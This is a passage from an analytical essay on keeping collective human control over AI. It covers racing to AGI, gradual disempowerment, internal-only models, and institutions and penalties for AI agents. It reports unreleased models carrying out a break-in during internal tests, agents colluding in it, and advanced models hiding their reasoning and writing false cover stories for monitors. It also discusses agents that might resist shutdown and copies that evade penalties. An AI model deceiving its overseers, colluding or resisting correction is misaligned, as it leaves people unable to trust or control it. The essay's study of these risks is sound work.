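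Putting a public body in charge would answer Palihapitiya, but an agency that can stop any training run can also stop those of a company the government dislikes. Judge Lin found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic, so the danger is more than theoretical. Amodei asks for a clear administrative procedure to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements, because the science of measuring the risks is so poor, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. A fixed rule, such as the same waiting period for everyone, would leave officials less room to favour some companies than case-by-case decisions would, but it would also treat a harmless model like a dangerous one.

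These objections assume that a country gains by winning the race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute this in *Against racing to AGI*, which considers the race between states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma much like that of Alder and Birch, then dispute its payoffs. They argue that a race makes several catastrophes more likely for the winner too, including a takeover by AI, the misuse of AI to dominate the world, and a war that a rival starts to avoid falling behind. Winning may also be less valuable than it seems, because the first country to build AGI may be unable to dominate the others. And a country's choice affects its rival's, since cooperation or careful deterrence can make the rival less likely to race.

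How far the danger of catastrophe changes the game depends on an assumption that is easy to miss. Take the original payoffs and suppose that, if anyone races, there is a 10 per cent chance of a disaster that is worth −11 to both sides:

- A lone racer gets 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 11 = 2.5, less than the 3 it would get if both slowed.
- Its rival, which slowed, gets 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 11 = −0.2.
- If both race and the chance is still 10 per cent, each gets 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 11 = 0.7.

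Racing alone is now a mistake. But a country that expects its rival to race should still race, because it gets 0.7 by racing and −0.2 by slowing. A disaster would hurt both countries equally, so slowing alone makes the country no safer. If each racer instead adds a separate 10 per cent chance of disaster, two racers face a 19 per cent chance and get 0.81 × 2 − 0.19 × 11, or about −0.5 each. That is worse than the −0.2 from slowing alone, so slowing is now better whatever the rival does.

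People who say "if we don't build it, they will" implicitly assume that one more racer adds little to the danger. That is plausible for two countries that use similar methods and are certain to finish within weeks of each other. It is much less plausible if each extra racer makes the others hurry, as in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, or if some racers might still decide not to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they find that certainty implausible. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, an American sprint could lead China to start racing.

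## Can people lose influence while every AI system does as it is told?

Suppose the race between developers ends well. The companies slow down, every AI system accepts correction from its rightful principal, and nobody uses obedient machines to seize power. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could still lose collective control, because companies, governments and audiences would each have good reasons to let AI do what people do now. Their argument has six steps:

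1. Economies, states and cultures serve human wants fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy. Economies, states and cultures also cannot run without human work and thought, so they have to give people some of what they want.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thought, both of these influences weaken.
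4. Where an economy or a state already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did.
5. Trouble in one area spreads to the others, as when a rich industry pays for favourable laws.
6. If all three areas go wrong together, people may become unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The argument relies mostly on the dependence described in the second step, which is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

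None of the steps requires a system to disobey. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, explains why the first people to delegate would feel successful. In its scenario, a financial firm buys an AI trading system that beats its rivals' human traders, so the rivals buy one too. Years later, a company's board overrules its AI, and the share price collapses because the AI had the better strategy. The board still has system control because it can switch the AI off, but using that control would now do the company too much financial harm.

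### The economy

Consumers account for about 70 per cent of spending in the American economy, and workers' pay has stayed at about 60 per cent of the economy's output for over a century. People can buy coffee because many others grow, ship and brew it, and because their own jobs pay them. Work also gives people a way to object to what a company does, since a company with a bad reputation has trouble hiring and a strike can close it.

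If AI does the work more cheaply, a company can run as many copies as it needs, even if its reputation would put off workers, and a strike no longer stops it. People who lose their wages also buy less, so companies have less reason to make what those people want. Earlier machines usually took over single tasks and left people the rest. A calculator does the arithmetic, but somebody still has to know what to calculate. AI may be able to do both. People could start to lose influence before AI can do their jobs, since a firm that expects to automate a job in five years has little reason to train anyone for it.

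People might lose influence and still be rich. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth but lose their share of influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and people command 90 of them. Later it produces 10,000 units a year and people command 500. They can buy more than five times as much as before, but their share has fallen from 90 per cent to 5. The smaller share matters for land and energy, because whoever spends the other 95 per cent can outbid them, but it hardly matters for films or medical advice, which AI can supply almost without limit.

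### The state

States need people to pay taxes, fight wars and carry out orders. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped make governments responsive, because a state has reason to build schools if it wants skilled workers and to extend rights if it wants willing soldiers. David Duvenaud, a co-author, told 80,000 Hours that democracy came from competition between nations, not from moral enlightenment.

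AI could take over much of what citizens and officials do for the state. Politicians would still pass laws, but they might rely on AI to propose and draft them and to explain existing law. A government would also lose the warnings it now gets when workers strike, taxpayers stop cooperating or officials quietly refuse to apply a bad rule.

A state's incentives could change if its revenue came mostly from automated firms instead of wages. Suppose a state raises 100 a year, 80 from wages and 20 from company profits. A generation later it still raises 100, but 10 comes from wages and 90 from automated firms. In both periods it can choose between two programmes that each cost 5 a year. Clinics and schools would raise the revenue from wages by 10 per cent, while power stations and data centres would raise the revenue from firms by 10 per cent.

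| | State that lives on wages | State that lives on automated firms |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from wages | 80 | 10 |
| Revenue from firms | 20 | 90 |
| Net gain from clinics and schools | 8 − 5 = 3 | 1 − 5 = −4 |
| Net gain from power stations and data centres | 2 − 5 = −3 | 9 − 5 = 4 |

In the first period, even a finance minister who cared nothing for the workers would pay to keep them healthy and educated. In the second, the same minister would build the power stations instead. The state also has less reason to keep people content in the second period. A month-long general strike costs it about 8.3 in the first period, because the firms can't run without staff, but only about 0.8 in the second. Preventing the strike with a concession costing 3 would therefore save the government money in the first period but lose it money in the second.

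Voters can still insist that the clinics stay open. The state can afford to lose 4 a year on them, and a government that closes them may lose the next election. Pensioners are an encouraging precedent. Most earn no wages and cannot strike, yet many governments treat them well, partly because they vote.

But people would depend more on voting for their influence than they do now. A government that rigged an election in the first period would risk strikes, unpaid taxes and the departure of skilled workers. In the second period these would do it little harm, so fair elections would depend more on courts, habit and whoever controls the security forces. Pensioners have not had to rely on their votes alone, because the workers around them expect to grow old too and so have a reason to support them.

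The closest real cases are rentier states, whose income comes mainly from sources such as oil. Kulveit and colleagues note that such governments can become more independent of their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) makes the same comparison and urges governments to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after people. Norway is a counterexample, because it has earned enormous sums from oil and is still a democracy. It had elections and independent courts long before oil, which supports acting early. But Norwegians still pay income tax and serve in the army, so Norway can't show how a democracy would fare if the state needed neither.

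### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues use "culture" to mean beliefs, habits and values as well as art. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, which roughly limits the harm they can do. A community that adopts ruinous beliefs tends to lose out to others, and its beliefs lose followers. AI can already write songs and discuss them with listeners, and in time it could make up much of the audience. A harmful idea could then keep spreading even if it ruined everyone who believed it.

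In one early, mostly harmless case in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a moody, hostile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the character became part of the training data for later models. Models from other companies would also behave like Sydney after a few lines of prompting.

Human culture might flourish even as it loses influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and larger audiences than before, but whose cultures remain marginal in the states around them.

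*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that disempowerment starts with culture, because culture is where people form the values they use to govern the economy and the state. If AI gradually persuaded people that machines should make the important decisions, an honest election would put that view into effect. An observer would struggle to distinguish this persuasion from a sincere change of mind, so the cultural part of the argument is the hardest to test.

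### Can one area correct another?

States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains both, so a healthy area might repair a failing one. The same connections can also do harm, as when tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence governments and public attitudes.

A repair can also move the problem elsewhere. If machines take people's wages, a government can tax the machines and pay everyone an income. People can then buy food, but a government that once depended on their taxes now controls their income. In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Duvenaud predicts that many citizens would become something like full-time activists, because they could get ahead only by persuading the government to pay their group more. A tax on AI use would have the same problem if it funded such an income. Giving people shares in the automated firms might make them less dependent on each year's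 budget, though they would still need courts to protect the shares.

### What researchers have measured

Much of this argument is a forecast, but researchers have begun to measure parts of it, mostly in individuals. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people. In the first, one group had an AI assistant for 12 fraction problems and then lost it without warning for the last three. That group solved 57 per cent of the last three, while people who had never had the assistant solved 74 per cent. The first group also skipped more of them (20 per cent, compared with 11 per cent), although wrong answers carried no penalty.

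The first trial may exaggerate the effect. It excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could avoid exclusion by copying the assistant's answers. The second trial tested everyone's skill before the assistant appeared. The gap shrank to six percentage points (71 per cent against 77), and the difference in skipping was too small to rule out chance. A third trial, on reading comprehension, found a gap of 13 points (76 per cent against 89).

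How people used the assistant may matter. In the second trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, while those who said they had asked for hints solved 76 per cent. But people chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between them may explain the result. The sessions lasted 10 to 15 minutes, and people attempted the final problems immediately afterwards. Nobody yet knows whether the effect would last until the next day or grow over years of use.

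People can lose a skill without losing control. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who have satellite navigation and forget how to steer by the stars. The loss matters when people need the skill to judge a machine's output. An official who can no longer work out a benefit claim by hand may not notice when the algorithm gets one wrong, and so won't know when to stop it. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) models a government in which delegation and loss of skill reinforce each other. The model's rates are assumed rather than measured, so it can't show how fast any real ministry is changing.

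Sharma and colleagues also looked for disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They count people as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are false, their judgements are not truly their own or their actions conflict with their values. Claude models rated the conversations, and the researchers checked a sample of the ratings against human ones. About one conversation in 1,300 had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. About one in 2,100 showed signs that the user had adopted distorted beliefs.

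Around 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. Some users sent romantic messages they had asked Claude to write and later regretted it, making comments such as "it wasn't me".

Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. A company that trained its model on such ratings could therefore make the problem worse while giving its users what they liked. This would be a small-scale example of the fourth step in Kulveit and colleagues' argument. Moderate and severe cases became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, though a change in who gives feedback could explain the rise.

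These studies provide little evidence about collective control, because people can take bad advice about their romantic relationships and still vote sensibly. There is much less evidence about institutions. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues observe in *The AI Power Disparity Index* that researchers have paid little attention to measuring shifts of power among those who build AI and those it affects, and they propose an index for doing so. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI makes and the complexity of new laws.

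Without such figures, estimates of the danger are mostly opinion. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, one anonymous participant estimated a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe if current practice continues and 5 per cent with practical, cheap precautions. The participant explained that such precautions seldom address gradual disempowerment.

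### Would obedient advisers raise the alarm?

Tom Davidson, who also worked on *AI-Enabled Coups*, objects in his rough notes *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that if AI systems do as they are told, people can tell them to watch for signs that people are losing influence. He expects leaders to have truthful and extremely capable advisers, and to want to know if they are about to lose power. Since a few countries and companies lead in AI, only dozens of people would need to agree on a remedy, and AI could help them negotiate. Ordinary people could use advisers too, for example to compare candidates or organise a union.

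This is a good reply to any story in which nobody notices what is happening. But people must also be able to act on a warning without falling too far behind their competitors. Suppose half of an economy's capital belongs to firms whose boards review every important decision, and the other half to firms that leave the decisions to AI. If the first group grows by 7 per cent a year and the second by 10, the firms with reviews still own 37 per cent of the capital after 20 years. That leaves time to notice the trend and pass a law requiring reviews everywhere. If the second group instead grows by 40 per cent a year, the firms with reviews end up with about half of one per cent. The argument therefore depends on how strong the competitive pressure is. Davidson fairly complains that Kulveit and colleagues discuss this too abstractly for anyone to judge it.

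It also matters whom the AI adviser works for. A ministry's system might serve the ministry's interest in a larger budget better than it serves the citizens. Some people may also not want the truth. Davidson, who tries to construct the best case for gradual disempowerment, imagines customers who prefer assistants that play down the danger and companies that sell such assistants. The approval ratings in the Claude study make that easier to believe.

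A commenter quoted in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claims that corrigibility, in a broad sense, would solve the problem. The version that Potham and Harms propose is close to this, because the system's only ultimate aim is to keep its principal able to understand and correct it. Such a system would try not to make its principal helpless, but it would have no comparable aim towards the people its principal employs or governs. Those people could therefore lose their influence even while every principal kept control of their AI system.

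### Who would own the machines?

Davidson's main economic objection is that if wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. Even if AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax more than half of it and give it to humans. People with money would also still decide which films and songs made a profit. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among a few people. Davidson guesses that a scenario in which the technical problem of alignment is solved but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

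This explains who would spend the other 95 per cent in the earlier example. The difference between a few rich people and no people at all matters enormously for human survival, but it matters less for collective control, which a society has already lost if its course depends on a few owners.

Ownership may also protect people less than Davidson suggests. England's landed aristocracy was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Property rights depend on a state that enforces them, so people who live on dividends would depend on a state that no longer needed their work. If they lost their savings, they could not fall back on wages as people can today.

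People may also keep a formal power long after it has stopped having any effect, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king doesn't set the taxes. English kings noticed they were losing power, however. Charles I fought a civil war against Parliament and was executed.

People might resist losing influence to AI. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of gradual loss include only feedback that makes matters worse. They show a society sliding towards disaster without serious opposition, although people have often organised to redirect or resist technologies. Jedlička thinks the biggest upheaval could come before the most advanced AI does, because people would react in anticipation.

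In 2026 polls, most Americans said that AI was developing too fast, which fits this prediction. But opposition works best while people have something to withhold. In the tax example, a month's strike costs the state ten times as much in the first period as in the second. Davidson suggests that people can wait, since a gradual problem will be easier to understand once it is under way. They would understand it better by then, but they might have less power to do anything about it, as in the Collingridge dilemma.

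### Did societies serve people in the first place?

The first step of the argument is open to doubt. *Repression meets resistance* (2026), by Donner, Hartmann and Plate, reports that autocracies are a clear majority of the states it reviews, though it excludes the long-established Western democracies. Even in a democracy, most people may have little influence. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions in the United States between 1981 and 2002 and concluded that when most citizens disagreed with economic elites or organised interests, the majority generally lost. Other scholars dispute how much this shows, partly because the rich and the middle class usually want the same policies.

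Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends only on the claim that a society would serve people worse if it stopped needing them. They say they don't mean that societies are just or satisfy everyone. A dictator who needs soldiers and farm workers has some reason to keep them alive, and would lose that reason if he stopped needing them.

The doubt weakens the second step more. Rulers needed peasants for thousands of years and gave them almost no say in government, and today's autocracies also depend on human labour. So being needed is not enough to make a government responsive. It must also matter what kind of work people do and whether they can organise, leave or refuse. The loss of human work might therefore do less political harm in some countries than the argument implies, because people there have little influence to lose. Someone living under a dictatorship might benefit more from a free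 AI doctor than from bargaining power that was never enough to get them a clinic.

### When is handing over control a loss?

People sometimes delegate because a machine does the job better. Davidson calls humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks refusing to hand over control to well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. 80,000 Hours accepts that a society run by benevolent AI might look like a utopia, and that humanity might one day choose to make way for AI. But it worries that people will hand over control without meaning to, in a way few would endorse.

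Chin and colleagues propose a definition of control that helps separate these cases, because it requires people to be able to reset their goals as well as achieve them. A town that lets AI run its buses may have fewer delays and so achieve its goals better. It stays in control if it can later decide to prioritize remote villages, and can change the system or go back to human dispatchers. If it can't, it has lost some control even if the buses run well.

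*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* warns that handing tasks to AI can weaken the institutions through which people object, even when each delegation looks reasonable. Suppose the town also lets AI answer complaints, audit the accounts and write the local news. Residents like each service, and the council can cancel any of them. But the council has told the complaints system to reduce the number of complaints, and the system does so by making the form longer. The auditing system reports the drop as an improvement, and the news system publishes that report. Buses no longer stop in the poorest district, and the council is now less likely to find out, even though each system has done what the council asked.

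The residents approved each of these services but never considered them together. To endorse the whole arrangement, they would have to know how the services affect one another and be able to check them independently, for instance by paying a few inspectors to ride the buses.

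## Can institutions stay in charge of AI systems that nobody can correct?

If an AI system that runs a town's buses stops serving the poorest district, the council can still cancel the system. That last resort depends on control over the system itself, which may not be possible with some future AI systems. A society could refuse to build any system it could not correct, or it could try to govern such systems by law, as it already governs people and companies.

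### Refusing to build

A society can control the trajectory of AI without controlling any machine, by forbidding systems it could not correct. This counts as control under Chin and colleagues' definition, provided that somebody would otherwise have built the system. A ban would change the trajectory if three companies were about to train such a system, but not if nobody knew how to make one. An unenforced ban does not count as control, even if nobody happens to break it.

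A society can also reverse a decision to forbid a system, but it cannot reverse a decision to run one that nobody can stop.

How long this control lasts depends on who else could build the system. If training it costs $10 billion today and the cost halves every year, a government can watch the few companies that could pay for it now, but after ten years the cost would be about $10 million and thousands of organisations could afford it. If there is a 5 per cent chance each year that somebody evades the ban, it has only about a 36 per cent chance of lasting 20 years. While the ban lasts, researchers could learn how to make the system correctable, and then the society would no longer need the ban. If they fail, the society has to enforce it against more potential builders every year.

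Once somebody runs a system that nobody can correct, society can no longer veto or reverse that decision. It can still forbid the next such system. It can also bar this one from hospitals, but that rule does little if the system can break into the hospitals' computers.

### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

A company can also train a model and then limit who uses it. In November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep their strongest future models for internal use only. Mills's sources, more than two dozen, described unreleased models that were far more powerful than the public ones and hard or even impossible to control in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new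 models.

Using a model only inside the company that built it protects the public from some dangers. Criminals cannot rent the model, and the company can run fewer copies, on computers it can switch off. The company could still offer outsiders products for fields such as science and mathematics.

But the policy does little about a model that the company's own staff cannot control. Unreleased models carried out the Hugging Face break-in during internal tests. An internal model may also work on the company's code and help develop its successor, so its faults could spread to later models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The policy would also give a company's leaders sole access to the strongest systems, one of the situations that Davidson and colleagues fear could lead to a coup.

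The public has no part in this choice and could not hold the companies to it. Employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage. In both cases, the company still makes the decision. An internal-only rule is therefore an exercise of institutional authority, but it gives society no collective control unless it is backed by law.

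### Governing agents that nobody can retrain

Societies govern bankers and company directors without being able to rewrite their motives, even though both may fight correction in court for years. Societies penalize harmful acts, hold people liable for damage, and divide power among offices that can check one another. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a similar approach to AI. Legal systems deter some of the worst acts without first settling what everybody ought to do, so legislators could restrain AI systems before people agree on what values those systems should have.

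In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) work out how this might apply to large groups of AI agents. They worry that agents that behave well alone may do harm together, as when pricing agents learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Their remedy, like the fine on racing developers, is a penalty larger than what an agent gains by breaking a rule. If an agent would gain 10 points by fixing prices, any penalty above 10 is enough when monitors catch every offence. If they catch only one in five, the penalty has to be above 50.

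A public chart, kept outside the agents, lists the rules and penalties. Software monitors the agents' actions and messages and moves an offender from "active" to "warning", "fined" or "suspended". Agents can regain their standing through good conduct, and human regulators can inspect the record. The software responds only to conduct, so nobody needs to know what goes on inside an agent.

Other proposals would have AI systems check one another. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) point out that a courtroom works because the roles of judge, attorney and jury are defined regardless of who fills them. They want similar roles for AI agents, with people working alongside the agents. A labour department's AI system might audit a company's hiring algorithm, and a court's system might assess whether a ministry's risk scores meet constitutional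 standards. They argue that without such systems, financial regulators would have to police AI-assisted trading with spreadsheets.

*AgentCity* (2026) gives AI agents a legislature. The agents set the budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work, and software carries out their decisions. People judge disputes and set the constitutional rules, such as the point at which the software freezes an agent. The agents thus decide what work to do but not how they are evaluated. If the human judges fail to respond to a warning, the software freezes the suspect activity.

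Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, similarly proposes that people decide what the agents are for and which risks are acceptable, while the agents choose their methods. The people who hold this authority must answer to those affected. Törnberg doesn't assume that rules made for humans will work on machines, and proposes experiments in which matched groups of agents operate under different rules, a cleaner comparison than anyone can run on human societies.

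### A hundred copies and one penalty

Prison stops even a burglar who does not fear it, because a person has only one body. An AI agent is much harder to punish because it can run as many separate copies at once. Suppose 100 copies of a pricing agent each score 1 point a day by pricing honestly and 1.2 by fixing prices. Over 30 days, price fixing gains them an extra 600 points in total. A regulator then catches one copy and suspends it for 30 days, so it loses 30 points. If the copies share a goal, they are still 570 points ahead. Suspending all 100 would take away 3,000 points, but the regulator would first have to know that the copies belong together.

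*How to Count AIs* (2026) addresses this problem with two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties every action by an AI to a human principal, so that the law can hold that person responsible. "Thick" identity distinguishes one AI agent from another. To create thick identity, the article proposes a new kind of company, run by AI systems, that could own property, make contracts and appear in court. The company would own the computing power its AI systems need, so those systems would have a reason to share control only with systems that had the same goals. Each company would also have something to lose if a court ruled against it.

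But giving agents something to lose, so that they are easier to punish, might also make them harder to correct, because they could try to protect it. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) warns that agents designed to value their own money could come into conflict with their principals, and that agents designed to value their freedom could resist shutdown.

Agents without such interests may ignore penalties. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society in which AI agents could commit crimes and receive sanctions for them. Most of the sanctioned agents offended again, and the median time to the next crime was one hour in the game. One agent, Anchor, received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile included an instruction to create conflict, and it treated a report against it as more conflict rather than as a setback. One agent's behavior cannot show how agents in general respond to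 punishment, but this case illustrates that a penalty deters an agent only if it sets back the agent's own goals.

Pierucci and colleagues accept that AI systems may lack the moral commitments, emotions and concern for reputation that help to keep people honest, and conclude that AI needs formal penalties all the more. Some of their penalties don't rely on deterrence or on changing what an agent wants, since a suspended agent cannot offend whether or not it minds the suspension. But someone must be able to enforce the suspension, and that ability is a basic form of control over the system.

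*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) considers agents that accept the law as a guide to conduct, rather than obeying it only to avoid penalties. Many people obey the law this way, and agents that did so would need less policing. But a developer would have to train that attitude into them, and a regulator would have to find out whether the training had worked.

Another problem is that AI agents can act much faster than courts. An agent that acts once a second can take 259,200 actions in the three days before a hearing. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that the law must operate at the time of each act, including acts by copies of an agent and by agents that other agents create. Only software can enforce rules that quickly, so people would have to be able to correct the enforcement software as well. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) adds that AI agents may come to write and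 enforce the laws that govern them.

Checks between AI systems also fail if the systems have the same faults. Törnberg warns that seemingly independent agents may share a model and its errors, so their agreement may be weak evidence that they are right. The suggested remedy is to choose reviewers from different operators and model families, and to record each reviewer's judgement before the reviewers see one another's. This may be hard to arrange while three companies supply most of the language models that businesses use. The labour department could find that its auditor and the hiring algorithm run on the same model.

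Agents may also help one another instead of keeping one another in check. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the break-in.

*Guardrails Between Agents* and Törnberg both ultimately rely on the people and organisations that run the agents, who can be sued and care about money. This is sensible for most systems, but it works poorly for the most dangerous ones. Suppose a company worth $50 billion expects to earn $1 billion from a system with a 1 per cent chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society should not want the company to run the system. But the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected liability is only $500 million and it still expects to profit. And if nobody can stop the system, a lawsuit may compensate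 some of the victims but won't end the harm.

### When the overseers cannot follow

Judges, auditors and legislators need to understand roughly what they are judging. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theorists of government have always taken this for granted, because those governing and those governed had similar minds. To test the assumption, Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any person or institution. It holds a limited public office, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. People may suspend or abolish the office and must renew its mandate regularly. Rost assumes that the system at least tries to do its job.

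In this example, people have to oversee a machine that has authority over them. Rost applies six tests, first to existing institutions and then to the imagined one.

| Test | An existing example | Result for the far abler system |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: can citizens assess its reasons? | A Wisconsin court let a secret risk score inform criminal sentences but not determine them | Fails, and needs new theory |
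| Accountability: can people see what it does, demand explanations and impose consequences? | Central banks publish minutes and answer to legislators, who can influence appointments | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility: can people correct it or shut it down? | The Roman dictator Cincinnatus resigned after 16 days | Unsolved, and depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination: can people prevent it from interfering as it pleases? | Governments, a parliament and courts check the European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
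| Subsidiarity: does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Twelve national parliaments objected to an EU proposal in 2012, and the Commission withdrew it | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience: can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Governments added layers of financial supervision after the crisis of 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

Disclosure alone would not fix the failure of legitimacy. The maker of the Wisconsin risk score kept its workings secret for business reasons and could have published them. With a far more capable system, citizens might be unable to follow the reasoning even if they could see every step.

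The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. Governments usually deal with a dominating institution by replacing its officials or narrowing its powers. Neither helps much if an AI system's power comes from being more capable than humans. This gap in ability also threatens subsidiarity, because legislatures might hand the system one field after another, each time for the good reason that it performs better.

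Rost finds that a large enough gap makes several safeguards fail together. Normally, one safeguard can make up for weakness in another. A central bank, for example, can be secretive and still answer to a legislature that understands inflation and can influence who runs the bank. But if overseers cannot judge what a system is doing, they cannot assess its reasons, question its performance or contest its decisions. Something similar may already happen with current models. According to Mills, researchers have seen the most advanced internal models hide their reasoning or write a false "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An overseer who relied on that story would be wrong about both what the model did and why.

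Rost's argument is weaker where people can check work that they could not have done themselves. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. A mathematician can check a proof step by step without being able to discover it. A treaty inspector's claim that a state has hidden missiles in a certain tunnel can also be checked fairly easily. But few public decisions can be checked this way. Nobody can check in advance that a tax will reduce poverty in 20 years, and by then the system may have changed so much else that nobody can tell what the tax did. Rost suggests confining such a system to matters that people can judge by results.

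Rost considers only one system but acknowledges that several could check one another. Government would then depend less on any single system, but shared faults and collusion would again be problems.

### Is it necessary, or right, to control the machine?

People have never controlled the weather, but they control their food supply fairly well with barns, irrigation and trade. Chin and colleagues want people to keep this kind of control, whether or not they can command AI systems. Command is not enough by itself, just as a great harvest is not enough to feed a farmer who cannot cook. A society that kept grain reserves and drivers who know the roads could still eat if an AI system that nobody could correct disrupted deliveries.

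Taking precautions is good advice for systems that cause trouble by accident. But an AI system with a goal might find a way around each precaution, so the more capable the system, the more capacity people need to carry out their plans despite it.

Nyholm (2022), in *A new control problem?*, asks whether people should want complete control over AI. Self-control is widely seen as good, and controlling an AI system that acts as an extension of oneself or one's organisation may be a form of it. But controlling another person completely is wrong, and complete control over an AI system would be morally troubling if the system were a person or even represented one, as a lifelike robot might. A lack of control over such a system might also be dangerous. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons and worries more about what controlling a humanlike robot would symbolise. Nyholm's preferred solution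 is not to build such robots without a very strong reason.

Chin and colleagues mention a reply by Vacek, who favors limited but considerable control over AI. This seems the more practical standard. An employer may direct an employee's work but not the employee's religion, and few people think this limited control wrongs the employee. If some AI systems deserved similar protection, however, their owners could not retrain them at will. Institutions would then have to govern those systems more as they govern citizens, and would face the difficulties that copies and weak penalties cause.

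*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) would already replace obedience with coexistence under rules that keep arrangements fair and reversible, which requires that somebody be able to reverse them. In its simulations, both too little and too much governance can produce bad results, including domination and stifled development. These results come from a mathematical model, so they cannot show how much governance a real society needs.

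### Ability, reach and irreversibility

Nyholm recounts that in August 2021 Elon Musk said Tesla's planned humanoid robot would be slow enough for a person to outrun and weak enough to overpower. A society could tolerate such a robot even if nobody could correct its programming, because people could physically restrain it.

The more capable a system is, the less people can rely on such substitutes for correcting it. They may be unable to restrain it, tell which penalties would deter it or judge its explanations. No single authority can disconnect a million copies in many countries, and hospitals and banks that depend on those copies may not want anyone to try. Courts and legislatures also learn largely from harm that has already happened, which does not work when the harm cannot be repaired. When a pricing agent overcharges customers, by contrast, a court can order refunds and a legislature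 can change the rules.

A society might therefore tolerate an uncorrectable system that was brilliant at mathematics, as long as it ran on one isolated computer and people checked its proofs. If the same system ran everywhere and could do permanent damage, the society would need to be able to correct or stop it. Otherwise, people could control the system only before switching it on.
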